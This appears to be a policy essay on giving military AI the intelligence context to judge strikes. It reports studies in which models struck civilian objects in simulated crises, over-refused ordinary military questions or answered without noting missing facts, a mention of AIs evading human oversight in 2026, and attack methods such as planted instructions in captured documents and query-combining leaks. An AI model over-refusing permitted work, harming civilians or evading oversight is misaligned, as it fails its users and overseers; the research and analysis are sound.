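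Models also handle conflicting reports badly. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and scored the tactical quality of their plans from 0 to 1. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with the original facts, but only 0.48 when the researchers replaced 40% of the tactical information with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. The models tended to choose one report and ignore the contradiction. If one report said there were drones at target 417 and another said it was an empty workshop, the sensible response would be to stop and find out which report is more recent.

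### Too willing and too reluctant

When models are free to choose targets, some choose civilian ones. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 act for countries in 90 simulated crises. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also became more tolerant of civilian harm as a crisis went on. The average casualty value of their strikes, an estimate of the civilian harm each would cause, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Secrecy did not cause this behavior, so more information might not have helped. The models tested are older and publicly available, and military versions may behave differently.

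In other tests, models refused ordinary military questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 31 general-purpose models refused 221 questions that US Army veterans had written as realistic examples of what soldiers ask. Refusal rates ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 45.1% and GPT-5.2 refused 95.2%. The veterans chose questions that a model might classify as unsafe, so the rates for everyday military work would be lower. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if general-purpose ones look unhelpful.

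The same study includes a second set of 1,047 questions written by an AI. Many are unanswerable because they use invented terms or leave out essential details. One asks about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment without identifying the carrier. No general-purpose model cited a lack of information in more than 12.4% of its responses. GPT-5.2 did so in 1.1% and refused to answer in 89.7% on grounds of safety or policy. Some of those refusals may have been appropriate, but an officer would not learn from them that a fact was missing or which one to supply.

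Refusals can depend on quite superficial features. Johns and colleagues found that terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to make some models refuse questions about lawful conduct. Li, Wang and colleagues report that the three commercial models in their study consistently refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused the equally violent scenarios set in the former Soviet Union. More refusals did not mean better legal judgment. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and complied with the law in 88.5% of the legal tests, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1% and complied in 92.0%.

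Making models more or less reluctant to follow all orders would therefore reduce one kind of error but increase another. The Pentagon wants few refusals, but a model that simply refused less often would also carry out more orders that it should question.

### A test that nobody seems to have run

*WARBENCH* comes closest to testing an AI that must judge an order without the intelligence behind it. In one test, the researchers deleted 20% to 80% of the sentences in each scenario. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.82 with 20% missing, to 0.74 with 40% and to 0.52 with 60%. When more than 40% was missing, the models did not reliably become more cautious or ask for more information. If the facts about terrain and nearby civilians were missing but the troop numbers remained, the models often just compared the troop numbers.

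That result is worrying for target 417, but the score covers only tactics (the choice of targets, the use of forces, timing and the protection of one's own troops). A model would earn no points for asking who lives next to the target. Li, Wang and colleagues measured legal compliance only when the models had the complete scenario, so their results don't show whether violations increase when facts about civilians are missing.

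Few tests cover this area of law, and *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) describes coverage of human rights and international law as comparatively thin. No published study seems to have given models the same military order with and without its intelligence file and compared their answers with an expert legal judgment.

Existing research supplies most of the method for testing this. *AM-Bench* (2026) runs the same task with complete instructions and again with some of the information removed. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests legal judgments in a similar way, describing the same air strike twice with the attacker and the victim swapped. Changing only one thing shows what caused any difference in the answers.

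To build the test, military lawyers would write pairs of fictional files that lead to the same order, which is lawful given the facts in one file and unlawful given those in the other. For target 417, the drones are in the workshop in one file and left on 6 May in the other. A separate group of lawyers would judge every file independently. The test would count only the files on which they agreed, since experts can reasonably differ about proportionality. The lawyers would also list in advance the facts that would settle each case.

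Each model would then receive the material in several forms, with a new session for each.

| What the model receives | A good response | The mistake it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| The order alone | Says that the order does not show whether the strike is lawful, and asks about the workshop and the neighbours | Guessing |
| The order and the full file | Reaches the same judgment as the lawyers | Poor legal judgment |
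| The order and the file without the deciding fact | Asks for that fact | Missing the gap |
| The order and a bare statement that lawyers approved it | Gives the statement some weight and asks what they checked | Too much trust |
| A routine order to deliver fuel | Carries it out | Needless questions |

The fuel delivery is there so that a model can't do well by questioning everything. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that AbstentionBench includes answerable questions for the same reason.

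The main result would be the difference between a model's approval rates for lawful and unlawful strikes. If a model with the intelligence file approved 92% of lawful strikes and 12% of unlawful ones, the 80-point difference would show that it uses the facts. With the order alone, the difference should be zero apart from chance, because the lawful and unlawful versions have the same wording. The approval rate would still matter, because a model that approves 95% of orders without the file would let through 95 of every 100 unlawful strikes.

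The testers should also answer the model's questions, sometimes with the fact and sometimes by saying that it is secret, and record what the model does next. When a model asks for clarification, *AM-Bench* instead estimates its result from its performance with complete instructions, which assumes that the answer would fill the gap completely. The poor results after good questions in *PersonaCUABench* suggest that this assumption is too optimistic.

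The workload would be manageable. The *WARBENCH* scenarios took three to five hours each to check and annotate, so 200 files would take about 600 to 1,000 hours. Other AI models could do much of the scoring if lawyers wrote detailed checklists for them. On a sample of 27 scenarios, AI judges matched human experts 88.9% of the time with such checklists and 71.1% without them.

Officers and military lawyers should take the same test, because a model that asks too few questions might still ask more than the people who now do the job. An armed force would also need to repeat the test on the exact version of the model it uses, with the same instructions and access rules. The results would not predict how many unlawful strikes a model would let through in a real campaign, because half of the strikes in the test would be unlawful and nobody knows the proportion in a real campaign.

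## What would giving an AI the full context put at risk?

An AI that had read the whole file on target 417 could judge the strike much better than one with only the order, but it would also hold secrets that most of its users aren't allowed to see. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at CSIS, calling this "kind of a Catch-22". She told Fortune magazine that an AI can't do its job with too little information but knows too much once it has enough.

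The legal check needs very little information. One line of the 7 May report, which records that the group has taken its drones away, would be enough to stop the strike, and the informant's name is irrelevant. But nobody can tell beforehand which file contains that line, so the search has to cover many files, and most of the danger comes from searching so broadly.

Brian Raymond, another former CIA analyst, told Fortune that if a search had no limits, an analyst who works on Iraq could ask for the real names of the agency's informants in some part of Asia. Raymond's company, Unstructured, prepares secret files for AI systems and so profits from this worry, but the worry is reasonable because the analyst would have a clearance and a computer on the right network but no need to know the names.

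### When harmless facts add up

Suppose a caterer's delivery note lists sixty extra breakfasts for an air base at 04:30 on 9 May. A public notice closes a strip of airspace to civil aircraft for two hours that night. A staff calendar shows cancelled leave for three interpreters who all speak a dialect found in only one valley. None of these facts is secret, but anyone who has all three can make a good guess at where and when troops will carry out a raid.

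Something similar happened in Vietnam. An American investigation code-named Purple Dragon, which began in 1966, traced some of the enemy's advance warning of B-52 raids to routine flight notices sent to air traffic controllers.

Combining unclassified facts can reveal a secret that none of them reveals alone, a problem known as aggregation. Section 1.7(e) of Obama's Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify such a compilation, but only if the connection it reveals meets the order's ordinary tests for secrecy.

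American judges call the same idea the *mosaic theory*. In Halkin v. Helms (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War wanted to know whether the NSA had intercepted their messages. A federal appeals court in Washington let the government refuse to answer, and compared intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of innocuous pieces. In CIA v. Sims (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of institutions that had worked on its secret experiments on controlling human behaviour, because a foreign spy service might use them to identify individual researchers. In 2003 the Washington appeals court let the Justice Department withhold the names of people it had detained after the September 11 attacks. The government had argued that a full list could show al-Qaeda how the investigation was going.

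The legal scholar David Pozen criticised this line of cases in the Yale Law Journal in 2005. He accepted that the theory is basically sound, since people do combine scraps of information, but objected that agencies used it in ways nobody could disprove. Officials can claim that any document would be dangerous if combined with facts an enemy may already have, and they need not show what the combination would reveal. This argument can justify almost any secrecy, so Pozen wanted judges to examine such claims more closely.

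AI makes the mosaic theory more credible and also easier to abuse. Combining scraps of information used to take teams of analysts months, but a model can now read thousands of documents in an afternoon. Lawrence quotes Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warning that adversaries could piece together secrets from separately declassified data, and that the Pentagon's AI classification pilot might speed this up. Wallin also thinks the vast majority of information isn't very sensitive. An official who wanted to keep an embarrassing file from a legal reviewer could cite Wallin's warning and ignore his view that most information isn't very sensitive.

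An AI with wide access would also constantly produce new compilations. Each answer might combine items that no person had combined before, and some answers would contain secret information that nobody had marked as secret. According to an Air Force notice that Lawrence cites, only a few hundred defence officials have the authority to decide that new information is secret, so they could not check every answer. If the pilot system succeeds, it will become the single reference for all the department's original classification decisions, which would itself be a compilation of what the department most wants to hide.

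### Looking up, holding and learning

The risks of giving an AI secret context differ a good deal depending on whether it looks up documents for one question, holds many files in its working memory at once, or is trained on the files.

Looking up documents is called *retrieval*. Engineers first convert each passage in a document library into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When an analyst types a question, the system converts it in the same way, finds the closest passages and copies them into the model's prompt. The model then answers from those passages. In the secure version that German describes, the system often deletes the question and answer when the session ends, and the model never changes.

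When someone mislabels a document or gives a user the wrong permissions, a retrieval system usually exposes only the few passages it fetched. *Permit* (2026) describes a subtler danger, in which a model recombines or infers information that a document filter was supposed to hide. For example, the planning staff's own records might show that the surveillance aircraft stopped watching the workshop on 7 May. A model could infer that another source had reported a change there, without seeing the informant's report. A security officer would consider that inference a leak, even though it would give a military lawyer a useful warning.

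A model's working memory is the text it can take into account at one time. If an AI has the informant's reports, the intercepted call, the video log and the damage estimate for target 417 in working memory together, it can compare them, as a legal reviewer must. But anything it writes afterwards may draw on all four, and nobody can reliably tell which sources a given sentence used.

An old computer security rule, the *high-water mark*, gives every output the secrecy level of the most secret thing the system has read. Under that rule, the drone unit couldn't read a flight plan that this AI had written for it. Relaxing the rule means trusting the AI to leave the secrets out, and even a yes or no can hint at them. An enemy can also plant instructions for the AI in documents that are later captured, and an AI that obeyed them would have access to every compartment.

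Training a model on the informant's report adjusts the billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine how the model responds. After training, the model holds no separate document that an agency could label or withhold. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model's knowledge as entangled and spread across the whole network, with no particular part holding a particular fact. The agency therefore could not simply delete the report from the model. The paper also says that current models have no built-in mechanism for giving users different answers according to their permissions.

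A trained model can leak information without being attacked. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) warns that models trained on files from separate departments can leak during routine work, such as drafting an email. *Fragments to Facts* (2025) studies a deliberate attack, in which someone who already has a few keywords tests a trained model for a private detail that goes with them. Its example is a patient whose medical record is known to mention "covid" and "hypertension". An enemy who knew the name of a village and its furniture workshop might use the same method to identify an informant.

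### The Pentagon's plan to train on secrets

MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, models on classified networks could already read secret documents to answer questions, but they did not learn from them. The plan would put surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the models themselves.

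Under the plan, a copy of a model would go into an accredited data centre, where the Defense Department would combine it with classified data. The department would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials wanted to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the training worked. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* says the training would probably lead to more accurate and detailed answers, for instance about situations that resemble past events the public has never heard of.

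According to Engadget, Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review he was concerned that one model might serve the whole department and give people information above their clearance. He was not very worried about the secrets reaching the public, because only the military would have these versions of the models.

Leaks between departments are harder to stop than leaks to the internet because the people who could cause them are already inside. Someone has to carry a secret off an isolated network to put it on the internet, but an authorised user can move it from one department to another just by asking the AI a question, perhaps without realising that the answer is off limits. Many people could also ask such questions. Senator Warren's office cites the department's figure that more than 1.3 million employees used its AI within five months, although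 German reported in April that the department's main chatbot platform handled only unclassified work.

Little is publicly known about what happened to the plan afterwards. The agreements of May 2026 put eight companies on the classified networks, but the department did not publish the terms. In July, Senator Warren's office requested the full contracts and asked nine further questions on topics such as autonomous weapons, surveillance and testing, but none of the questions mentioned training on classified data. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They include one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks, but the government had blacked out large parts of many documents.

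Suitable places for the training may soon exist. Constantin (2026) reports in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos are to run an AI cloud for American intelligence and defence agencies inside accredited secure data centres. The plan is not evidence that anyone will train models on secrets there. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report that the training has begun or that the department has dropped the idea. This means little, because the department would have good reason to keep such a project quiet.

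If the training does go ahead, another recent policy, using models from several companies, would complicate it. Vincent quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology official, calling it a mistake to have relied on a single company's model. Using several models protects the military if one supplier falls behind or withdraws, but training them all on the same secrets would create several sets of parameters to guard.

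### Facts that no document states

Security staff could try to make training safer by first deleting the most sensitive facts from the material. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could work out a missing fact from the hints that remained. The researchers gave five well-known cities code names such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, describing its distance and direction from other places. Those places were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, the researchers added small errors to the distances, and no statement gave the city's real name.

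When the researchers asked which city a code name stood for, the model gave the right answer 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. It also tended to pick the right local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries. The model did not write out its reasoning, so anyone monitoring its output would have seen only the conclusion.

If a defence ministry deleted the location of a secret base from every document, thousands of old travel claims might together still reveal it, even though each would show only a mileage and a starting point.

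Models also picked up statistical patterns. In another experiment, Treutlein and colleagues trained models on tosses of simulated coins that came up heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling the two kinds apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The researchers could identify which kind of coin a model had trained on from its answers in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and in all eight with GPT-4. In the same way, a model might learn how often a unit attacks before dawn, even if no report contains that figure.

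These results have limits. The researchers built the training sets for these tests, whereas real archives are messy and contain mostly irrelevant material. The models did poorly on some of the harder tasks, and the researchers judged the ability too unreliable to appear in situations that matter for safety, at least with the models of the time. But those models are now very old, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, so it would be unwise to assume that today's models make fewer connections.

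*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several later studies that found similar effects in other settings. In one, models trained on examples of insecure code could describe their own code as insecure. In another, a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Training on a narrow set of military reports could likewise change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, and testers would not know in advance which tasks to check.

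*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models absorb more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones. This could cause problems for an agency that uses cover stories. A model trained on an office's false entry and on later records that contradict it might learn to discount whatever that office writes, and its answers could then reveal that the cover story is false. This is a guess, since the experiments used much simpler material.

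### Answers that leak only together

Secrets can also escape when no model has trained on them and every answer looks harmless. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested this in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* with 119 invented scenarios, each dividing the information among several AI agents. In one scenario, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, another has a list of purchases and a third has insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition. From this the attacker can infer something that no agent had on record, that John is probably worried about his heart.

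The researchers measured how often the agents kept the attacker from learning the secret, and how often harmless requests that also needed several agents still succeeded. They compared several defences. In the simplest, each agent reasoned step by step about the question it received. In a stricter one, the agents also considered what the questioner might be trying to piece together. In a third, the agents pooled their records of past questions and answers and voted on whether to reply, with a single objection enough to block the reply.

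| Model | Defence | Secrets protected | Harmless requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Considering the questioner's aim | 88.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Pooled records and a vote | 86.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Step-by-step reasoning | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Considering the questioner's aim | 96.6% | 52.9% |
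| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pooled records and a vote | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | Step-by-step reasoning | 70.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5 | Considering the questioner's aim | 94.2% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5 | Pooled records and a vote | 88.0% | 66.3% |

The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan for combining the answers. A real spy would have to work out the plan alone, so the results are close to a worst case. Even so, no defence was very good at both protecting the secret and answering the matching harmless request. The best result on the strictest measure, which required both, was 61.8%.

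Pooling the agents' records of everything they had told anyone worked fairly well, but it would be hard to do across military compartments. Each agent's own files stay private, but the shared record contains the pieces an attacker is trying to collect. Some office would have to hold that record for all the compartments, and that office would become a target.

The stricter defence could also obstruct a legal reviewer, who gathers information much as a spy does. To check target 417, a reviewer would ask one agency about the informant's latest news, another about the video and a third about the family next door, then combine the answers. An agent that tries to guess the questioner's purpose could easily refuse to answer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this defence cut the success rate of harmless requests from 65.9% to 52.9%, and those requests involved shopping records and work travel, which are less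 sensitive than a planned attack.

### One reader of everything

Few people have ever had close to the full context. Dana Priest and William Arkin reported in The Washington Post in 2010 that only a handful of Pentagon officials, known as Super Users, were entitled even to know about all of the department's secret activities. One of them said he would not live long enough to be briefed on everything. Lack of time therefore limited how much any one person could put together, but it would hardly limit an AI.

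People with wide access to secrets have done great damage. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables in 2010. Edward Snowden, a contractor whose job as a systems administrator gave him access to far more than he needed, took a huge collection of NSA documents in 2013. An AI has no debts, grievances or political convictions of the kind that move people to leak, or at least none that anyone can count on finding. Its operators can record everything it reads and writes. They can also erase its working memory, whereas a retired official still remembers secrets.

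In other respects, an AI with the full context would be more dangerous than Manning or Snowden. A person with wide access talks to a few dozen colleagues and would probably be suspicious if a stranger asked for a list of informants, but an AI service might answer thousands of people a day. A trick that gets a secret out of one copy of a model will usually work on every other copy, whereas bribing one official doesn't compromise the rest. The threat of prison also deters most people from leaking secrets, but it doesn't deter a model.

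If a model has trained on secrets, a thief could try to extract them by copying its parameters, which are stored as files, instead of tricking the live system. The thief could then question the copy elsewhere for years, and the operator's logs would not show it.

The AI itself is a concern, as well as outsiders. Lawrence mentions several prominent incidents in 2026 in which AI evaded human oversight. An AI that did so with access to every compartment of classified intelligence could do more harm than one that had seen only a grid reference.

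Whether an AI is a greater risk than a person depends mostly on how the military uses it. A fresh copy that reads one target's file, gives its judgment to a few people and is then wiped may well be safer than a human reviewer. A permanent assistant with access to every file and thousands of users would be a greater risk than any single official.

### What the remedies cost

The usual safeguard is to retrieve only documents that the user may read. Developers can enforce this limit in software or rely on the model to follow it. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) examines how reliably language models follow access rules, and *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* favours deterministic checks, which give the same result every time. Such a check can block a document before it reaches the model, so no prompt can get the model to reveal it.

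Such a check becomes very restrictive when people share a session, because a safe system would then use only the documents that everyone present may read. In the command centre that handled the Hawija strike, the system would have excluded whatever the Dutch could not see, so the Americans in the room would have had a less informed assistant.

Engineers can keep compartments apart during training by giving each its own model. But a full model for every possible combination of access would be impractical, since ten compartments can be combined in 1,023 ways. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes an alternative called AdapterSwap, which leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small add-on module for each level of access. The system loads only the modules that match a user's permissions, so ten compartments need only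 ten modules.

This addresses much of Mehta's worry about leaks between departments. It protects less well against inference, because a user with two modules may draw conclusions that neither contains alone. A reviewer with only one module, however, has too little information. In the HiddenBench experiments, groups of models did badly when each model had only part of the facts.

A sanitised summary such as a tearline protects the source, but it leaves out whatever its writer thought unimportant. The CIA's comment about the residential neighbourhood beside the factory in Hawija apparently never reached the Dutch. A tearline can also go out of date. The one for target 417 will still list the drones as present on 9 May unless someone revises it after the report of 7 May. Patil and colleagues point out that sanitising each agent's information separately does not prevent leaks when the information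 is combined.

Deleting intelligence after use works well if the AI retrieved it or held it in working memory, but hardly works at all if the AI was trained on it. Deletion also destroys evidence. After the strike at Baghuz, an Air Force lawyer had to order the units involved to keep their video. If an AI had advised on that strike and then wiped its session, no investigator could have found out what it had read.

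Deletion also makes a patient attacker harder to catch. Someone who asks one innocent-looking question a day leaves a pattern only if the system keeps the earlier questions. In experiments, Patil and colleagues gave the history of past questions to agents that already had a list of sensitive combinations. GPT-5 then protected 92.1% of the secrets, up from 75.9%, but Qwen3-32B fell from 35.8% to 29.8%, so a history helps only a model that can use it. A sensible compromise would be to wipe the AI's memory but keep a log that only investigators can open, although the log would then need as much protection as the files.

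### A search that cannot find the report

Permission-limited retrieval is the most practical of these remedies, and companies already sell it to the American government. It also does the most to prevent an AI from judging whether a strike is lawful.

German gives the example of an Iraq analyst who asks an AI system for the latest count of American warships in the Persian Gulf. The system can answer because her library contains the relevant secret reports. It can't answer her questions about China, because the library has no secret documents on China and the model never trained on any. A security officer would consider both results correct.

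Suppose that on 8 May the officer planning the strike on target 417 asks whether anything has changed at the workshop. The system searches the files he is allowed to read. It finds eleven nights of video and a summary of the informant's original report, and answers that there is no sign of change. The informant's report of 7 May is in a compartment the officer can't access, so the system doesn't search it. If the informant had sent nothing on 7 May, the officer would have received exactly the same answer.

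The filter worked correctly. The document that reports the drones have gone also contains clues to who reported it, so a rule that hides the document hides both. The officer may even be worse off than if he had never asked, because where he once had an old report and perhaps some doubts about it, he now has what looks like a fresh check of the whole file. The lawyer who reads "no sign of a change" may also think the whole file was checked.

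Wider permissions for the officer would solve the problem for target 417. But he can't know in advance which compartment he will need for the next target, so he and every other planner would need access to nearly all of them. Better classification would help somewhat, because some of the facts that decide whether a strike is lawful don't need a compartment. The neighbours already know about the family of five behind the east wall, for example. The drones' departure does need one, because so few people could have reported it that revealing it could expose the source.

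The system could at least describe its search accurately by answering "No sign of a change in the files open to you; other files may exist" instead of "no sign of a change". If this sentence appears on every answer, it reveals nothing about the informant. For the same reason, it gives the officer no information about target 417, and he will probably stop reading it after a few hundred targets. A warning that appeared only when a hidden report contradicted the answer would get his attention, but it would also reveal to him that someone close to the group had talked.

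## Can a reviewer with access vouch for an order without leaking secrets?

Someone with access could read the files that the officer planning the strike on target 417 cannot see, and tell him only whether anything in them contradicts the order. A *cleared reviewer* is a person or AI given access to the relevant compartments to check an order's legality. An *attestation* is the reviewer's statement, passed down with the order, that the order has passed named legal checks.

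Governments already use looser versions of this arrangement. Its main difficulties are that even a one-word verdict reveals something about the secret, and that the people who keep the secret often choose the reviewer.

### Target 417 gets a reviewer

On the afternoon of 8 May, the planning staff sends the draft order and its target file to the reviewer. She searches all the reporting on that location, including the compartment the staff cannot open, and uses it to check the strike against the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. If the strike meets them, she signs an attestation, which the staff attaches to the order. The drone unit, or the AI working for it, checks the signature and the conditions before acting. If the strike fails any of the rules, she does not sign, and she explains why only to someone cleared to hear it.

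If the informant reported on 7 May that the drones had gone, the reviewer finds the report and withholds her signature. The drone unit never learns that there is an informant. If the drones are still there, the unit might receive this with its order:

> Target 417, west end, one 500-pound guided bomb, 02:40 on 9 May.
> Military use: I searched all reporting held on this location. The latest relevant information is less than 48 hours old.
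> Civilian harm: I checked an estimate that covers the workshop, the house next door and any stored explosives. The expected harm is not excessive.
> Precautions: I compared other available weapons and times.
> This statement is void if the weapon, aim point or time changes, or if the house holds more than five people.
> It lapses at 01:00 on 9 May unless I renew it.
> Reviewer 12, 8 May, 19:30.

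The form lists separate checks because a reviewer could call an order "lawful" without having checked everything. At Hawija, Dutch officers relied on an estimate of zero civilian deaths that left out secondary explosions. If the form has a line about stored explosives, the reviewer has to ask how much is in the building before signing it.

The date matters because a workshop can change overnight. But the exact time of the last report might help the armed group work out which conversation the informant passed on, so the reviewer gives the report's maximum age instead. A condition such as "Void if the grey van leaves" carries a similar risk, because it would reveal that someone had seen drones in the van. It is safer to use conditions that the unit can check itself and that any surveillance aircraft could have supplied, such as the number of people in the house.

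The 01:00 deadline allows for late news. If another report arrives at midnight, the reviewer doesn't renew the attestation. A broken radio link also stops the strike, so some lawful strikes will be stopped too.

American procedure already includes a step where such a check could fit. The joint targeting manual of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) advises commanders to consider the intelligence agencies' concerns before attacking, including what intelligence would be lost in the strike. The agencies should be able to raise those concerns again if considerable time has passed. A commander could ask at the same time whether anything the agencies hold casts doubt on the target.

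One reviewer with access to everything would create the aggregation risk that compartments exist to prevent. Each agency could instead have its own reviewer, and a simple program could release the attestation only if all the reviewers agreed. This arrangement would catch the 7 May report, which is decisive by itself. It would be much worse at catching a danger like the one at Hawija, which showed only when someone put separate details together.

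### Four lawyers and a compound in Abbottabad

*Before bin Laden Raid, Obama Administration's Secret Legal Deliberations* (Anchorage Daily News, 2015), by Charlie Savage of The New York Times, describes an unusually small group of cleared reviewers. By the spring of 2011, the CIA's general counsel, Stephen Preston, and the National Security Council's legal adviser, Mary DeRosa, had known for more than six months that the agency might have found Osama bin Laden in Pakistan. They visited the Pentagon's two top lawyers and asked what they called a hypothetical question about capturing a "very high-value target".

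The conversation was too vague to be much use. Preston told DeRosa afterwards that the Pentagon lawyers would need to know the secret to help, and about five weeks before the raid the White House allowed officials to brief them. Until then, these experienced lawyers had only a hypothetical question, which put them in roughly the same position as an AI that has only a grid reference.

The four lawyers could not consult their aides, so they did their own research. They exchanged drafts by courier and, days before the raid, wrote five memos on Pakistan's sovereignty, when to tell Congress, the plan to kill bin Laden, his possible detention and his burial at sea. Preston wanted a record in case the operation went badly and someone accused them of inventing their reasons after the fact.

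Some of the legal advice reached the Navy SEALs who carried out the raid as a practical limit they could follow without reading any memos. One of them, Matt Bissonnette, recalled a lawyer from Washington telling them not to shoot bin Laden if he was naked with his hands up.

A bare attestation that the raid was lawful would have concealed doubts about its legal basis, though. The sovereignty memo relied on a disputed exception for countries "unwilling or unable" to deal with a threat on their territory, and there was no precedent for using it without first asking the country to act. According to Savage, the lawyers also believed that the president could choose to violate international law in a covert operation. A reviewer can disclose that sort of doubt without revealing the target, for example by writing "The legal basis is disputed" on the form.

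The lawyers were also prepared to accept an alternative plan to bomb the compound, which would have killed dozens of civilians nearby. The president's advisers rejected it partly for that reason. An attestation covers only the law, so a commander still has to decide whether a lawful attack is worth carrying out.

### A prohibition without its reason

A no-strike list is a more routine way to pass down a legal conclusion. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction since replaced, the commander for each region approved and distributed the list. Defense Intelligence Agency analysts tracked religious, cultural, educational and other sites, and the agency's medical intelligence centre tracked hospitals and clinics.

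A pilot can obey an entry without knowing who identified the building or how. The entry also affects strikes on other buildings, since NATO (2016) doctrine tells planners to take particular care with targets near a listed site. (The United States objected to the paragraph, because it derives the duty to limit incidental harm from proportionality and not from distinction.)

The list works because most of its entries, like the Kunduz hospital, aren't secret. But suppose the families of several informants are hiding in an ordinary house, and the armed group would kill them if it found them. The house is civilian, so nobody may attack it, but anyone with a list that included it would know where to look. The American database gives entries category codes, such as one for a type of medical site. An entry for the house might attract attention if it had no code, and a false code would be a cover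 story.

A cleared reviewer could keep the location to herself and withhold attestations only from strikes that threaten the house. That protects the families better than a published entry, but her decisions still depend on where the house is.

### Why a useful verdict must leak

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave computer scientists a strict definition of keeping a secret. *Noninterference* means that what one group of users does has no effect on what another group can see. To test for it, write down everything that everyone has done in the system, delete the secret group's actions, and work out what an outsider would see in each case. For every possible history *w*, secret group *G* and outsider *u*, the rule requires that

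what *u* sees after *w* = what *u* sees after *w* with *G*'s actions deleted

The definition applies to paper-based offices as well as computers. SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, describes it as a successful basis for military systems that hold information at several levels of secrecy.

In the case of target 417, the secret group's actions include the handler's filing of the 7 May report. Noninterference requires that deleting this action not change what the drone unit sees, so the unit must receive an attestation in both versions of the case or in neither. If it receives one in both, the reviewer vouches for a strike on an ordinary workshop, and if it receives none, she can't vouch for a strike on a real drone factory. Either way, her verdict doesn't help the unit tell the two versions apart, and any verdict that did would break noninterference.

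A reviewer may still be able to vouch for an order, because Goguen and Meseguer's framework can describe permitted exceptions. They show how to write a rule under which two groups may affect each other only through a named channel. They thought it unnecessarily dangerous to exempt a "trusted process" from the rules altogether, and preferred to define exactly what each part of a system may do. For a reviewer, that would mean one signed form per order, with fixed fields and no room for remarks.

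The rule limits what the reviewer can send, but not what readers can work out from what is sent. The two researchers said they did not address that problem.

### Sixteen squares

Suppose the informants' families are in one of sixteen map squares, in columns A to D and rows 1 to 4. The reviewer vouches for every strike except those whose area includes that square. A spy on the planning staff proposes four strikes.

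| Proposed area | Verdict | Where the families can still be | Squares left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows 1 and 2 | Withheld | Rows 1 and 2 | 8 |
| Rows 1 and 3 | Approved | Row 2 | 4 |
| Columns A and B | Approved | C2 or D2 | 2 |
| Columns A and C | Withheld | C2 | 1 |

The spy could have chosen all four areas in advance, because every square produces a different pattern of verdicts. Each verdict halves the possibilities, so twenty verdicts would be enough to search a map of just over a million squares.

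Real strikes don't cover half a map, and a reviewer would probably question one that did. But verdicts on ordinary proposals also leak the location, only more slowly. If planners propose the squares one at a time, they find the families after about 8.4 verdicts on average. A careful officer who keeps a list of withheld attestations could learn the location by accident.

The reviewer in this example is honest, uses a minimal form and never mentions the families, but the spy can still locate them because her verdicts are correct.

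### Refusing without looking

Statisticians met a version of this problem in databases that answer questions about groups of people while protecting individuals. Suppose a database has revealed that the highest of three salaries is $50,000, and someone then asks for the higher of the first two. If the answer is $40,000, releasing it would reveal that the third person earns $50,000, so the database refuses. If the answer is $50,000, the database releases it. An outsider who knows this rule can therefore learn the third salary from the refusal.

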